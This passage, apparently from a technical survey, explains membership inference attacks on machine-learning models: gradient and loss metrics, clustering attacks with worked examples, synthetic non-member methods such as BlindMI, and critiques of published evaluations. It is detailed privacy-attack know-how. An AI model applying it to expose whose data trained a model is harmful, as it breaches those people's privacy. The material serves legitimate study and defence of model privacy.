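|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 64.3% | not tested |
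| Hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 73.4% | 67.1% |

Nasr and colleagues report the 67.7% for DenseNet in their results section but give 54.5% in their introduction. For CIFAR-100, they trained the attack models on 25,000 known members (half the training set) and 5,000 known non-members.

Gradient attacks beat output attacks in every row, but on DenseNet and the hospital records, a plain threshold on confidence (last column) comes within 0.6 points of the gradient attack. Most of the apparent benefit of gradients there came from comparing them with a weak output attack. Song and Mittal warn that badly chosen settings can make neural attacks underestimate leakage. Gradients most clearly reveal extra information on the shopping records, where they lead both output attacks by about six points.

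### Why a longer vector may add little

A feature vector with seven metrics holds fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence. Loss is a function of the confidence p_y, and any confidence above 0.5 guarantees a correct answer. With only two classes, modified entropy reduces to −2(1 − p_y) ln p_y, so it ranks examples exactly as confidence does, but in reverse. With more classes, it also reflects how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes, but little remains when p_y is close to 1. The gradient norm shrinks along with the loss.

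In two experiments, attacks that used more information were only slightly more accurate. He and colleagues tested the metrics one at a time on photographs of 40 kinds of place. Confidence gave 96.5% accuracy, entropy 95.8% and modified entropy 96.4%. Their best neural attack, which used all the probabilities and whether the prediction was right, gave 96.8%. Nasr and colleagues attacked an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 and reached 75.10% accuracy with the gradients of the last layer. Adding the gradients and outputs of all the other layers raised that to 75.18%.

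An attack model trained on labelled examples can learn which inputs to ignore. An attacker who clusters the vectors has no labels to learn this from, so three measurements that nearly duplicate the confidence would count three times in the distance between two candidates.

An additional metric is most useful when it captures information that the confidence lacks. For example, when a model is trained with label smoothing, the way it divides probability among the wrong classes provides such information.

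### Easy non-members and hard members

None of these metrics includes the per-example calibration that shadow models provide, so an easy non-member can look like a member, and a hard member like a non-member. Consider three photographs, with invented losses:

| Photograph | Loss if the model did not train on it | Loss if it did |
|---|---|---|
| A plain picture of a cat | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| An odd picture that the model memorises | 2.5 | 0.02 |
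| An odd picture that the model never manages to fit | 2.5 | 1.8 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the attack flags the plain cat whether or not it was in the training set, and misses the last picture even when it was. It correctly flags the memorised picture, but it also flags every easy non-member, because the plain cat has the same loss of 0.02 even when the model wasn't trained on it. No threshold can separate these two pictures, and adding the entropy or the sorted probabilities wouldn't help, since they would be nearly the same for both.

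Dodd and colleagues found this pattern in real classifiers. In an 18-layer network trained on CINIC-10, most members and most non-members had low losses, so the two groups overlapped heavily in that range. Most high losses came from non-members. The members that LiRA identified most confidently had a low loss in the target model but a high loss in shadow models trained without them. Training on these images had lowered their losses from the high-loss tail to the range of easy images.

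So the members that are easiest to identify with a shadow-model attack are among the hardest to identify from the raw loss alone. This also explains why Carlini and colleagues could use the loss on CIFAR-10 to identify some non-members, but no members, with near certainty.

To see what the raw loss lacks, Dodd and colleagues worked out LiRA's score for a simpler kind of model, which predicts a number and gives a variance for its prediction:

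Λ = ½ ln(σ²_out / σ²_in) + (y − μ_out)² / 2σ²_out − (y − μ_in)² / 2σ²_in

Here y is the correct number, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the prediction. The first term is large when training on the example makes the prediction much less uncertain. An attacker with access only to the target model doesn't know μ_out or σ²_out, so they can't tell whether training reduced the uncertainty.

Difficulty also varies by class, and an attacker who knows the classes can partly correct for this. On the hospital records, Song and Mittal raised the accuracy of the confidence attack from 64.7% to 67.8% by using one threshold per class instead of a single threshold for all classes. However, easy and hard examples within a class are still judged by the same threshold.

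### Overfitting, regularisation and model size

How badly easy and hard examples get mixed up depends on how differently the model treats its training data from other data. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, trained over 1,000 networks with the same 18-layer design on the same 30,000 CIFAR images. They varied the training and attacked each network with LiRA. Some networks used data augmentation, and others were copies of the same network saved before training finished.

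| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 100% | 76.6% | 19.56% |
| Random cropping | 95.8% | 84.3% | 0.73% |
| Random erasing and mirroring | 98.9% | 81.4% | 4.61% |
| All augmentations together | 94.9% | 89.2% | 0.18% |
| Stopped somewhat early | 97.4% | 73.2% | 8.31% |
| Stopped very early | 86.0% | 68.3% | 0.16% |

Augmentation makes it harder for the network to memorise any one version of an image. Using all the augmentations together cut the attack's success about a hundredfold and improved the classifier. Stopping training early also protects members, but it lowers accuracy.

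Some of that hundredfold drop may come from LiRA rather than from the target. When Rahmani and colleagues trained the shadow models with the same full mix of augmentations, the attack did worse than with ordinary shadow models, which suggests that the shadow models no longer imitated the target well. But augmentation also weakens attacks that make no per-example comparison. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found that simple cropping and flipping cut the best attack's accuracy from 82.8% to 66.9%, and a stronger set of random changes cut it to 59.9%.

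Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the gap between training and test accuracy predicts exposure better than test accuracy does. The gap is still a rough guide, since they found up to tenfold differences in the attack's success at the same gap. Two rows of the table differ by even more. LiRA found 4.61% of the members for the network trained with random erasing and mirroring, which had a gap of 17.5 points, and 0.16% for the network stopped very early, which had a gap of 17.7. The most likely reason is that the first network had fitted nearly all its training images and the second had not.

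Accuracy also doesn't measure further changes once an answer is right. He and colleagues followed a network through 100 passes over its training data. The accuracy gap levelled off at about 30 points after 40 passes, but the attack kept improving until about the 60th. On CIFAR-10, the attack's performance had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance between the entropy distributions of members and non-members, compared with 0.76 for the accuracy gap. This is not very surprising, since the attack uses the same probabilities that entropy is calculated from.

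The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Nasr and colleagues point out that their DenseNet leaked much more through its gradients than their ResNet, although the two had similar gaps between training and test accuracy, at 18 and 16 points. They attribute this to capacity, as DenseNet had 25.6 million parameters and ResNet 1.7 million. But DenseNet had also fitted all of its training images and ResNet only 89%, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of fit.

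Yeom and colleagues give cleaner evidence that capacity matters, from an experiment in which they rigged the training program. It added scrambled copies of each training image, with labels that only someone holding a key could predict. An accomplice with the key could then test whether any image was in the training set by scrambling it and checking the model's answer. Very small networks couldn't store the extra labels. Above a certain size, the accomplice's advantage was at least 0.9 on all three datasets. On MNIST, the rigged networks lost only 1.4 points of accuracy and hardly overfit. Ordinary training wouldn't normally leak membership in this way.

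Exposure also varies within a single model. Song and Mittal studied a classifier that sorts hospital records into 100 classes, and used each training record's modified entropy to estimate the probability that it was a member. The average probability for a class ranged from 0.50 in the safest classes, equivalent to random guessing, to 0.90 in the most exposed. These averages had a correlation of 0.94 with how much the model overfit each class.

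### Predicting exposure without shadow models

Dodd and colleagues use only the target model's losses to estimate how exposed it is, so developers don't have to run LiRA. The developer sets a loss threshold that only 0.1% of training examples exceed, then measures the share of test examples that exceed it. That share indicates how much of the high-loss tail is missing from the training set, and so roughly how many hard examples the model has memorised. Multiplying the share by a constant predicts LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

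Across ten kinds of image classifier and four datasets, the prediction had a root-mean-square error of 3.6 percentage points. The error was 8.6 points when the accuracy gap was used the same way, and 4.6 points when running RMIA with two shadow models. The prediction's error rose to 6.4 points on datasets that Dodd and colleagues left out when fitting the constant. In the small language models they tested, the losses have no such tail, and the AUC of the plain loss attack is the better predictor.

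Finding the most exposed examples takes more than the loss. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, began with linear regression, where they could calculate how much an example's expected loss falls when the model trains on it. To a first approximation, the fall is

2ε²h / (n − d)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features, and ε is the example's error relative to the true underlying line. The example's leverage, h, measures how far its features are from the average. An example is most exposed if it is both unusual and hard to predict. If either ε or h is near zero, the fall is small.

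For neural networks they apply a similar calculation to the last layer only:

score = gᵀH⁻¹g

g is the example's gradient, and H adds up the curvature of the loss over all the training examples. The squared gradient norm is just gᵀg, which treats all directions alike. Including H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the rest of the training set constrains the model only weakly, where a single example can move it furthest.

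Dorseuil and colleagues tested this on eight combinations of model and data, using 200 shadow models for each to identify the members most exposed to LiRA. They checked what share of the most exposed 1% were in the top 5% by each score. Choosing at random would find 5% of them.

| Target | Loss | Gradient norm | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% |
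| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% |
| Blood-cell images, last layer only trained | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% |
| Film reviews, last layer only trained | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

The gradient norm did worse than the loss in five of the eight tests, even though it requires white-box access. The new score beat the loss in every test except the one on the film-review model, which Dorseuil and colleagues suspect had learned very little during training. Scoring every example was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models.

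An attacker can't use either method directly, because Dodd and colleagues' estimate requires known members and non-members, and H is a sum over the training set, which only the developer has. A relatively high loss also has to be interpreted differently, since it marks the examples most at risk among known members but usually indicates a non-member in an unlabelled pool.

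## Dividing the candidates into two groups by clustering

An attacker without labelled examples has to guess where to set a threshold, and the guess can be badly wrong. In *CLMIA*, Chen and Liu (2024) attacked an 18-layer classifier of CIFAR-100 images using thresholds fixed in advance. A threshold on entropy gave 80.1% accuracy in predicting membership, but a threshold on the highest probability gave only 52.1%. Both metrics are computed from the same list of probabilities, so the threshold on the highest probability was probably just in the wrong place. The accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision with the share of members found) imply that this attack flagged nearly every member and about 96% of the non-members as members.

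Clustering instead finds the dividing line from the candidates' own measurements. If the measurements of members and non-members form two clusters, the attacker can draw a line between them without knowing whether any candidate is a member.

### From queries to two named groups

The procedure has four steps:

1. The attacker queries the target with every candidate and computes several metrics for each, such as the loss and the gradient norm.
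2. The attacker puts each candidate's metrics side by side in a feature vector and standardises them. This means subtracting a metric's average over the pool and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the vectors into two groups.
4. The attacker decides which group to call members, usually the one with the lower average loss or gradient norm.

Standardising the metrics keeps those with a large range from dominating the distances that clustering depends on. The drawback is that a metric containing only noise then counts as much as the loss, because both have the same spread.

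The last step is to decide which group contains the members, which requires outside knowledge because the algorithm doesn't label the groups. The usual rule is to choose the group with lower loss. Like the simplest loss attack, this relies on the tendency, described by Carlini and colleagues, for examples with lower loss to be *on average* more likely to be members. Swapping the labels turns an accuracy of 75% into 25%. Knowing the membership of one candidate isn't enough to label the groups reliably, since at 75% accuracy a quarter of the candidates are in the wrong group.

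### k-means on eight candidates

The simplest clustering algorithm, k-means, looks for the two groups that minimise

J = Σ ‖x_i − c_i‖²

where x_i is the standardised vector of candidate i and c_i is the centre, or average, of the group that contains it. The algorithm starts with two centres, often two candidates picked at random. It assigns every candidate to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting centres, so people usually run it several times and keep the result with the smallest J.

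Here is an invented pool of four members and four non-members. The attacker doesn't see the second column.

| Candidate | Truth | Loss | Gradient norm | Standardised | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Member | 0.02 | 0.3 | (−1.00, −1.09) | Low |
| 2 | Member | 0.05 | 0.5 | (−0.94, −0.97) | Low |
| 3 | Member | 0.10 | 0.9 | (−0.85, −0.73) | Low |
| 4 | Member | 0.90 | 3.0 | (0.58, 0.55) | High |
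| 5 | Non-member | 0.04 | 0.4 | (−0.96, −1.03) | Low |
| 6 | Non-member | 1.20 | 4.0 | (1.12, 1.15) | High |
| 7 | Non-member | 0.80 | 3.1 | (0.40, 0.61) | High |
| 8 | Non-member | 1.50 | 4.6 | (1.65, 1.51) | High |

Suppose the algorithm starts with candidates 1 and 8 as centres. Candidates 2, 3 and 5 are nearer to candidate 1, and candidates 4, 6 and 7 are nearer to candidate 8. The centres move to (−0.94, −0.95) and (0.94, 0.95), and a further pass changes nothing. The average gradient norm is 0.525 in the low group and 3.675 in the high group, so the attacker labels the low group as members. This correctly identifies three of the four members and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, for a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%.

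Clustering misclassifies candidates 4 and 5. Candidate 4 is a member that the model never learned to fit, and its closest neighbour is candidate 7, a non-member. Candidate 5 is a non-member that is easy for the model to predict, and both its metrics fall between those of candidates 1 and 2, which are members.

Running k-means for longer wouldn't fix either mistake. J is 1.69 for the groups it found and 11.05 for the true division into members and non-members, so the true division is a much worse clustering by this measure. The gradient norm doesn't help, because its correlation with the loss is 0.99 in this pool. Any loss threshold between 0.10 and 0.80 would give the same answers as k-means.

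K-means separates two groups with a straight line halfway between their centres, which suits round groups with about the same spread. But members often form a tight clump near zero loss while non-members scatter widely. In that case, k-means groups the nearer non-members with the members.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture allows for groups of different sizes and spreads. It treats the pool as draws from two bell-shaped distributions in an unknown proportion:

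p(x) = π N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + (1 − π) N(x; μ₂, Σ₂)

Here π is the share of the pool in group 1. Each group has its own centre μ and covariance Σ, which describes how wide the group is and which way it slants. The attacker looks for the values that maximise the log-likelihood, the sum of log p(x_i) over the pool. The usual algorithm starts from a guess and computes the probability that each candidate came from group 1:

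r_i = π N(x_i; μ₁, Σ₁) / p(x_i)

It then re-estimates π and each group's μ and Σ, using these probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

A mixture needs more data because it has more numbers to estimate, 11 with two metrics and 71 with seven, so eight candidates are far too few. One group can also shrink onto a single candidate, which makes the likelihood grow without limit unless the software enforces a minimum spread. Losses pile up near zero and have a long tail, so they don't follow a bell curve, but taking their logarithm first can help.

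r_i is the probability that a candidate belongs to group 1, which is not the same as the probability that it is a member. An easy non-member in the middle of the members' cluster would get an r_i close to 1.

*A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (Lyu and Chen, 2021) used a two-part mixture with very good results, though in conditions that favour the attacker. In federated learning, several participants train one model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. The paper's attacker runs the server and isolates one participant from the others, so that participant's model learns only from its own records. The attacker knows all of a record except one sensitive attribute, and must determine whether the record was in the training data before trying to recover that attribute.

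Lyu and Chen fitted the mixture to a single metric, the variance of the entries in the last layer's gradient. This was close to 0 for members and spread out more evenly for non-members. On shopping records, the attack was 99% accurate when the participant had 50 records and 100% when it had 100, as long as the participant used all of them in each update. With 1,000 records, the accuracy was 96%, and it fell to about 82% when the participant updated the model after every eight records. On location data, it was about 98% with 50 records and between 80% and 90% with 300.

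Lyu and Chen contrast their shopping results with the 73.4% accuracy that Nasr and colleagues got with a more complicated attack. But Nasr and colleagues' target model had trained on 20,000 records, and Lyu and Chen's had trained on 1,000 at most. A network that sees so few records, up to 100 times each, can memorise them. The attack's accuracy falls steadily as the number of records grows, which suggests that memorisation explains much of the difference.

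### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering looks at which candidates are close to one another, not at how far they are from a centre. It begins by giving every pair of candidates a similarity between 0 and 1:

w_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

The attacker chooses σ, which sets how close two candidates must be to count as similar. The algorithm then looks for the division into groups A and B that minimises the normalised cut:

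Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

The cut is the total similarity between candidates on opposite sides, and the volume of a group is the total similarity of its candidates to the whole pool. Minimizing the cut alone, without the volumes, would often separate one outlying candidate from all the others.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large pool, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. It puts the similarities in a matrix W and the sum of each row on the diagonal of a matrix D, and solves

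(D − W)v = λDv

The solution with the second-smallest λ gives each candidate a number, and strongly linked candidates get similar numbers. Splitting the candidates by these numbers gives the two groups.

This can find curved or elongated groups that k-means would split, if the points in each group are linked through close neighbours. However, it favours groups of comparable volume, and a poor choice of σ can ruin the result. It also needs a similarity for every pair of candidates, about 200 million pairs for 20,000 candidates, unless the attacker keeps only the nearest neighbours.

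On the eight candidates above, spectral clustering with σ = 0.5 makes the same two mistakes as k-means. Candidate 4 has a similarity of 0.93 to non-member 7, while similarities between the low and high groups are at most about 0.001.

### Compressing the metrics to one number

Nasr and colleagues did not cluster feature vectors directly. They first trained a neural network to reduce everything the attacker can observe to a single number:

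1. For each example in an unlabelled background pool that partly overlaps the training set, the attacker computes the target's outputs, the activations and gradients of its layers, and the loss.
2. Small networks process each kind of input separately, along with the correct class. An encoder then combines the results and outputs one number.
3. A second network, the decoder, uses only that number to reconstruct the loss, correctness, confidence, entropy and gradient norm. The attacker trains the two networks together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. (An appendix gives the decoder four outputs, one fewer than this list.)
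4. The attacker discards the decoder and runs the encoder on the candidates, which are separate from the background pool. Spectral clustering splits the resulting numbers into two groups. Because the numbers lie on a line, this amounts to choosing a threshold.
5. The attacker calls the group with the smaller average gradient norm members.

Reducing the five metrics to one number stops near-duplicate metrics from counting several times in the distance between candidates. However, the training doesn't use any information about membership. The encoder learns the number that best predicts the five metrics. Since all five reflect how well the model fits an example, the number probably measures mostly that, and a non-member that the model fits well would still look like a member.

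The table compares this attack with a shadow-model attack and with the supervised attack that learned from known members. All three have white-box access. The last column, calculated from the targets' training and test accuracy, shows how well an attacker would do by calling every correctly classified example a member.

| Target | Unsupervised | One shadow model | Known members | Member if classified correctly |
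|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 75.0% | 70.5% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 71.2% | 64.2% | 74.3% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 63.1% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| Hospital records (Texas100) | 66.3% | 65.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| Shopping records (Purchase100) | 71.0% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 60.0% |

The unsupervised attack was 1 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the shadow-model attack on every target. It also came within about 3 points of the attack that was given membership labels for thousands of training examples.

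### Weaknesses in the comparison

The shadow-model attack was a weak baseline. Nasr and colleagues trained one shadow model per target, while Shokri and colleagues had used at least ten. Song and Mittal later used a shadow model to set confidence thresholds, which beat the unsupervised attack on DenseNet (73.7%) and the hospital records (67.8%). The unsupervised attack did better only on the shopping records, with 71.0% against 67.1%.

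One likely reason for the weak result is that an attack model trained on one network's gradients doesn't transfer well to another. Two networks with the same design can store the same feature in different places, so a gradient entry in the shadow model may not correspond to the same entry in the target. On DenseNet, the white-box shadow attack (64.2%) did worse than the black-box attack that learned from known members (67.7%), even though it used more information about the target.

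The CIFAR-100 shadow models also shared most of their training data with the target. Each network trained on 50,000 of only 60,000 available images, so a shadow model and its target must have had at least 40,000 in common. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. It is hard to say whether it helped or hurt the shadow attack, but an attacker without access to the training data would not have shadow models with this overlap.

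AlexNet classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 44% of new ones, so an attack that labels an image a member whenever AlexNet classifies it correctly is 77.5% accurate. This attack needs no encoder, clustering or gradients, and it beats all three neural attacks on AlexNet. On the hospital records, clustering beats it by only 1.5 points. The strongest evidence for clustering comes from DenseNet and the shopping records, where clustering beats it by 11 or 12 points.

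The pools also suited clustering. Each test pool had as many members as non-members, 5,000 of each for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 of each for the other datasets. Both kinds came from the same distribution. That is good experimental practice, but it also gives the attacker an unusually convenient pool. (The sizes for the hospital records don't quite add up. The target had 10,000 training records, and 5,000 of them were in the background pool, which leaves too few for 10,000 separate test members.)

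Nasr and colleagues report only accuracy for the unsupervised attack. An accuracy of 71.2% could mean that the attack finds 60% of the members at an FPR of 17.6%, or 90% at an FPR of 47.6%. The accuracy alone is not enough to work out how many members the attack could identify at an FPR of 0.1%. Splitting the candidates into two groups gives only one TPR and one FPR, but an attacker could also rank the candidates by the encoder's number and try stricter thresholds.

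Finally, membership labels may have influenced the results. Nasr and colleagues trained each attack model for 100 passes and kept the version with the highest test accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires knowing who the members are, and they state no exception for the unsupervised attack. If all 100 versions were equally good, picking the luckiest would probably add only about one point, since the standard error of a 71% accuracy on 10,000 test images is about half a point. The gain could be larger if the encoder separates members well after some passes and badly after others, and a real attacker would have no way to pick the best version. The shadow-model attack presumably benefited from the same selection, so this casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the ranking.

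### Later attacks with few or no labels

*Unsupervised Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes UMIA, an attack that needs only black-box access. According to the abstract, UMIA uses no shadow model, requires no knowledge of the target or its training set, and performs about as well as the state-of-the-art supervised attack. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't explain how UMIA separates members from non-members. The supervised attack was presumably older and weaker than LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues didn't release until December 2021.

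Chen and Liu's CLMIA is unsupervised for most of its training. They describe it as the first use of unsupervised learning to train an attack model, although Nasr and colleagues had done this six years earlier. CLMIA is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two versions of the same thing. To make the two versions, Chen and Liu add dropout layers to copies of the target. These layers randomly set some values to zero, so the two copies give slightly different probabilities for the same candidate. Each version also includes the highest probability and the entropy. The attack model turns the versions into vectors z_i and z_j, and training minimises

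ℓ = −log [exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ)]

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how heavily the loss penalises similar vectors from different candidates. A low loss means that the two versions of a candidate are close together and far from every other candidate in the batch.

The other candidates include both members and non-members, so this loss doesn't pull members towards one another. To predict membership, Chen and Liu freeze the attack model, add a small network on top, and train the small network on examples whose membership is known. They used 600 or 800 labelled examples in some tests. An attacker with no labels couldn't train this network.

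Even with labels, CLMIA had mixed results against 18-layer networks. It reached 66.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.9% for an attack that used one shadow model, but on CIFAR-100 it reached 89.4%, compared with 97.0% for the shadow-model attack. When Chen and Liu skipped the unlabelled stage and trained only the small network, accuracy fell by between 5 and 12 points across nine combinations of dataset and network. This suggests that an unlabelled pool contains useful information about membership, but CLMIA needs labels to extract it.

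Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 use related statistics for different purposes. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaqim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) describes an attack on a model that generates artificial records. The attacker collects many of these records, clusters them to find dense regions, and examines the most central record of each cluster and the area around it. The idea is that the generator may produce many records close to real training examples. The clusters group similar artificial records rather than dividing candidates into members and non-members.

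*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) describes a mixture method for image generators. It estimates what share of a suspect collection was in the training set and does not judge each image separately. The method combines several membership signals in one feature vector, because no single signal is reliable on large modern generators. It then models the collection as

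p_U(s) = π p_M(s) + (1 − π) p_N(s)

where s is the feature vector, p_M and p_N are the distributions for members and non-members, and π is the share of members. Artificial images stand in for known non-members, so the method can estimate p_N directly. An ordinary Gaussian mixture has to find both distributions at once, and then still has to work out which one belongs to the members.

*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) describes an attack that uses anomaly detection instead of splitting the candidates into two groups. The target models learn to match text with images or sound, and the attacker sends them only text containing personal details. According to the paper, the vectors for non-members point in no particular direction, while those for members tend to point in certain directions. Anomaly detection describes what one group normally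 looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit, so in principle the pool doesn't have to contain both members and non-members, as clustering requires.

### When the groups follow something else

A clustering algorithm separates candidates by their largest difference, which may be their class rather than their membership. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) to a cat photograph that is a member and (0.80, 0.20) to a cat photograph that is not. The distance between them is 0.27. A dog photograph that is also a member might get (0.01, 0.99), which is 1.39 away from the first cat. Clustering these probabilities would separate cats from dogs. Sorting each photograph's probabilities from highest to lowest removes this problem, because both members then have (0.99, 0.01).

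Classes can still interfere because some are harder to classify than others. Nasr and colleagues found that the difference in gradient norm between members and non-members varied across classes in AlexNet, and that their attack worked better where the difference was larger. A single boundary for the whole pool can't adapt to this variation. Song and Mittal set a separate threshold for each class, but they needed a shadow model to do so. An attacker who knows the classes could instead cluster each one separately, but a pool of 20,000 hospital records in 100 classes averages only 200 per class, and each class would need enough members and non-members to form two groups.

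Within a class, clustering often separates easy examples from hard ones instead of members from non-members, as it did for candidates 4 and 5. This is especially likely when the model overfits only a little, because training then changes an example's loss by less than the normal difference between an easy example and a hard one, and clustering finds the larger difference. The attacker would see two clear groups and have no sign that they didn't reflect membership.

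Members' and non-members' scores often overlap too much to form clear groups. Suppose members' scores average 0 and non-members' scores average 1.1, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In a balanced pool, the best threshold is 71% accurate, about what Nasr and colleagues achieved on DenseNet and the shopping records, but the pooled scores form a single hump. Two equal bell curves produce two humps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.92. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but most of the attacks on well-generalised models have AUCs far below 0.92.

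When the metric's values form a single hump, k-means splits them near the middle. In a balanced pool, that is the best place for the boundary, and the attack flags 71% of the members and 29% of the non-members. If only 10% of the pool are members, the middle moves towards the non-members, and the attack flags about 84% of the members and 46% of the non-members, even with the same target and metric. If the pool has no members at all, the attack still flags about half of it. A Gaussian mixture can in theory estimate unequal shares, but many combinations of shares and spreads fit a single hump almost equally well.

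The difference between members and non-members can also shrink as the training set grows. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) studied a model that learns to match images with captions. For attacks based on the similarity between an image and its caption, Gomez derived an upper bound on the average gap between members and non-members. The bound is proportional to the number of passes over the training set divided by the number of training examples. In experiments that changed only the size of the training set, the AUC of one such attack fell from 94% to 51% as the set grew.

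Gomez also found that every published attack in the comparison fell to an AUC of about 51% when members and non-members came from the same distribution. The attacks' earlier success may have depended on differences between the two sources of data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, also traced apparent successes on language models to such a difference, with members and non-members coming from different time periods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point out that even subtle differences in distribution can let "blind" methods, which never query the model, do far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks.

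Distribution shift is a particular problem for clustering because it can create two groups that look like members and non-members. It can also lead the attacker to label the groups the wrong way round. If a hospital trained its model on difficult scans and the non-members in the pool are routine ones, the routine scans may have lower losses and smaller gradients. Clustering could then separate the two sources perfectly, but the usual rule would label all the routine scans as members. An attacker can partly check for this by clustering the candidates on properties that don't involve the model, such as their dates or image sizes. If that produces roughly the same two groups, the original split is poor evidence of membership.

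## Using made-up examples as known non-members

An attacker without membership labels can still get examples labelled as non-members by making them up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^3072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. A made-up image will therefore almost certainly not match anything in the training set. A shopping record with 600 yes-or-no entries allows about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ combinations. The argument is weaker for short records, such as census entries with a dozen attributes, because an invented person may match a real one.

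The attacker also needs the target model to respond to made-up examples much as it responds to real non-members. The size of the input space doesn't guarantee this similarity, and most doubts about these attacks are about whether it holds.

### A cut-off from random inputs

In the simplest attack of this kind, Salem and colleagues use 1,000 random inputs to set a cut-off on the target's highest probability. For images, they draw every pixel uniformly at random, and for yes-or-no records, they toss a fair coin for each entry. They found that a cut-off exceeded by only 10% of the random inputs worked well on most datasets.

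If random inputs behaved exactly like real non-members, this cut-off would give a false-positive rate of 10%. The attacker would then know this rate without any membership labels, which isn't possible with clustering.

On CIFAR-100, the highest probabilities for random images had a similar distribution to those for real non-members, and the attack worked well, but it did badly on shopping records with ten classes. Salem and colleagues couldn't apply it to census records or news articles, whose features have no clear bounds. They suggested collecting real records or articles from the internet, which would again require auxiliary data.

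Hui and colleagues later ran the same attack on other targets. It found 97% of the members on CIFAR-100 but only 0.3% on hospital records. (These percentages assume that their table swaps precision and recall for this attack. It seems to, since the printed figures for census records would require more false alarms than there were non-members.) Almost none of the real hospital records, member or non-member, reached the cut-off, so the target must have been more confident about random records than about real ones.

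### BlindMI

Hui and colleagues' own attack, BlindMI, uses the made-up examples as a reference group and compares the candidates with it. They describe four ways to make them:

- Run an existing image through a filter, such as one that keeps only the edges.
- Add random noise to an existing image.
- Generate every feature at random.
- Take examples from another domain, such as celebrity faces for a classifier of everyday objects.

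Filtered images attract the least suspicion from the service operator, because such filters are common in image processing. Adding noise is risky because a lightly noised copy of a training image is formally a non-member, but the target model may still respond to it much as it does to the original.

The attack sorts the target's probabilities for each example and keeps the top three. An attacker who knows the correct class keeps the top two and the probability of the correct class. BlindMI then measures how far apart two sets of these short lists are. For a set T of candidates and a set N of made-up non-members, the distance is

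D(T, N) = ‖ (1/n_T) Σ φ(y_i) − (1/n_N) Σ φ(y′_j) ‖

where n_T and n_N are the sizes of the sets, and φ maps each list of probabilities to a point in a space with many more dimensions. The attacker never has to compute φ, because squaring the distance leaves only averages of a similarity k(y, y′) between pairs:

D² = (average k within T) + (average k within N) − 2 × (average k between T and N)

BlindMI normally uses a Gaussian similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for very different ones. Statisticians call D the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

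The attack then works as follows:

1. Divide the pool into batches the same size as N, which is 20 in the main experiments. Take one batch as T and compute its distance d from N.
2. For each candidate in T, compute what the distance would be if that candidate alone moved to N. If the distance would grow or stay the same, list the candidate as a non-member.
3. After going through the whole batch, remove the listed candidates from T and compute d again.
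4. Repeat until a complete pass lists nobody. The candidates still in T are the supposed members.

Small batches keep the attack sensitive, since moving one example out of 20,000 would hardly change an average. (Hui and colleagues' text implies that the listed candidates join N for the next pass, but their pseudocode leaves N unchanged.)

In this simplified example, each candidate's score is its highest probability, and plain averages replace φ. Suppose the made-up examples score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and the candidates in the batch score 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.64. The averages are 0.60 and 0.88, so d is 0.28.

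Moving the candidate with 0.64 raises the batch's average to 0.96 and the made-up set's to 0.61. The distance between the averages grows to 0.35, so the attack lists this candidate as a non-member. Moving the candidate with 0.98 instead lowers the batch's average to about 0.85 and raises the made-up set's to about 0.70. The distance shrinks to 0.15, so this candidate stays in the batch, as do the other two. A second pass changes nothing.

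In this simple version, a little algebra turns the rule into a threshold. If the batch's average m_T is above the made-up set's average m_N, the attack lists every candidate whose score is at or below

c = [m_T/(n_T − 1) + m_N/(n_N + 1)] / [1/(n_T − 1) + 1/(n_N + 1)]

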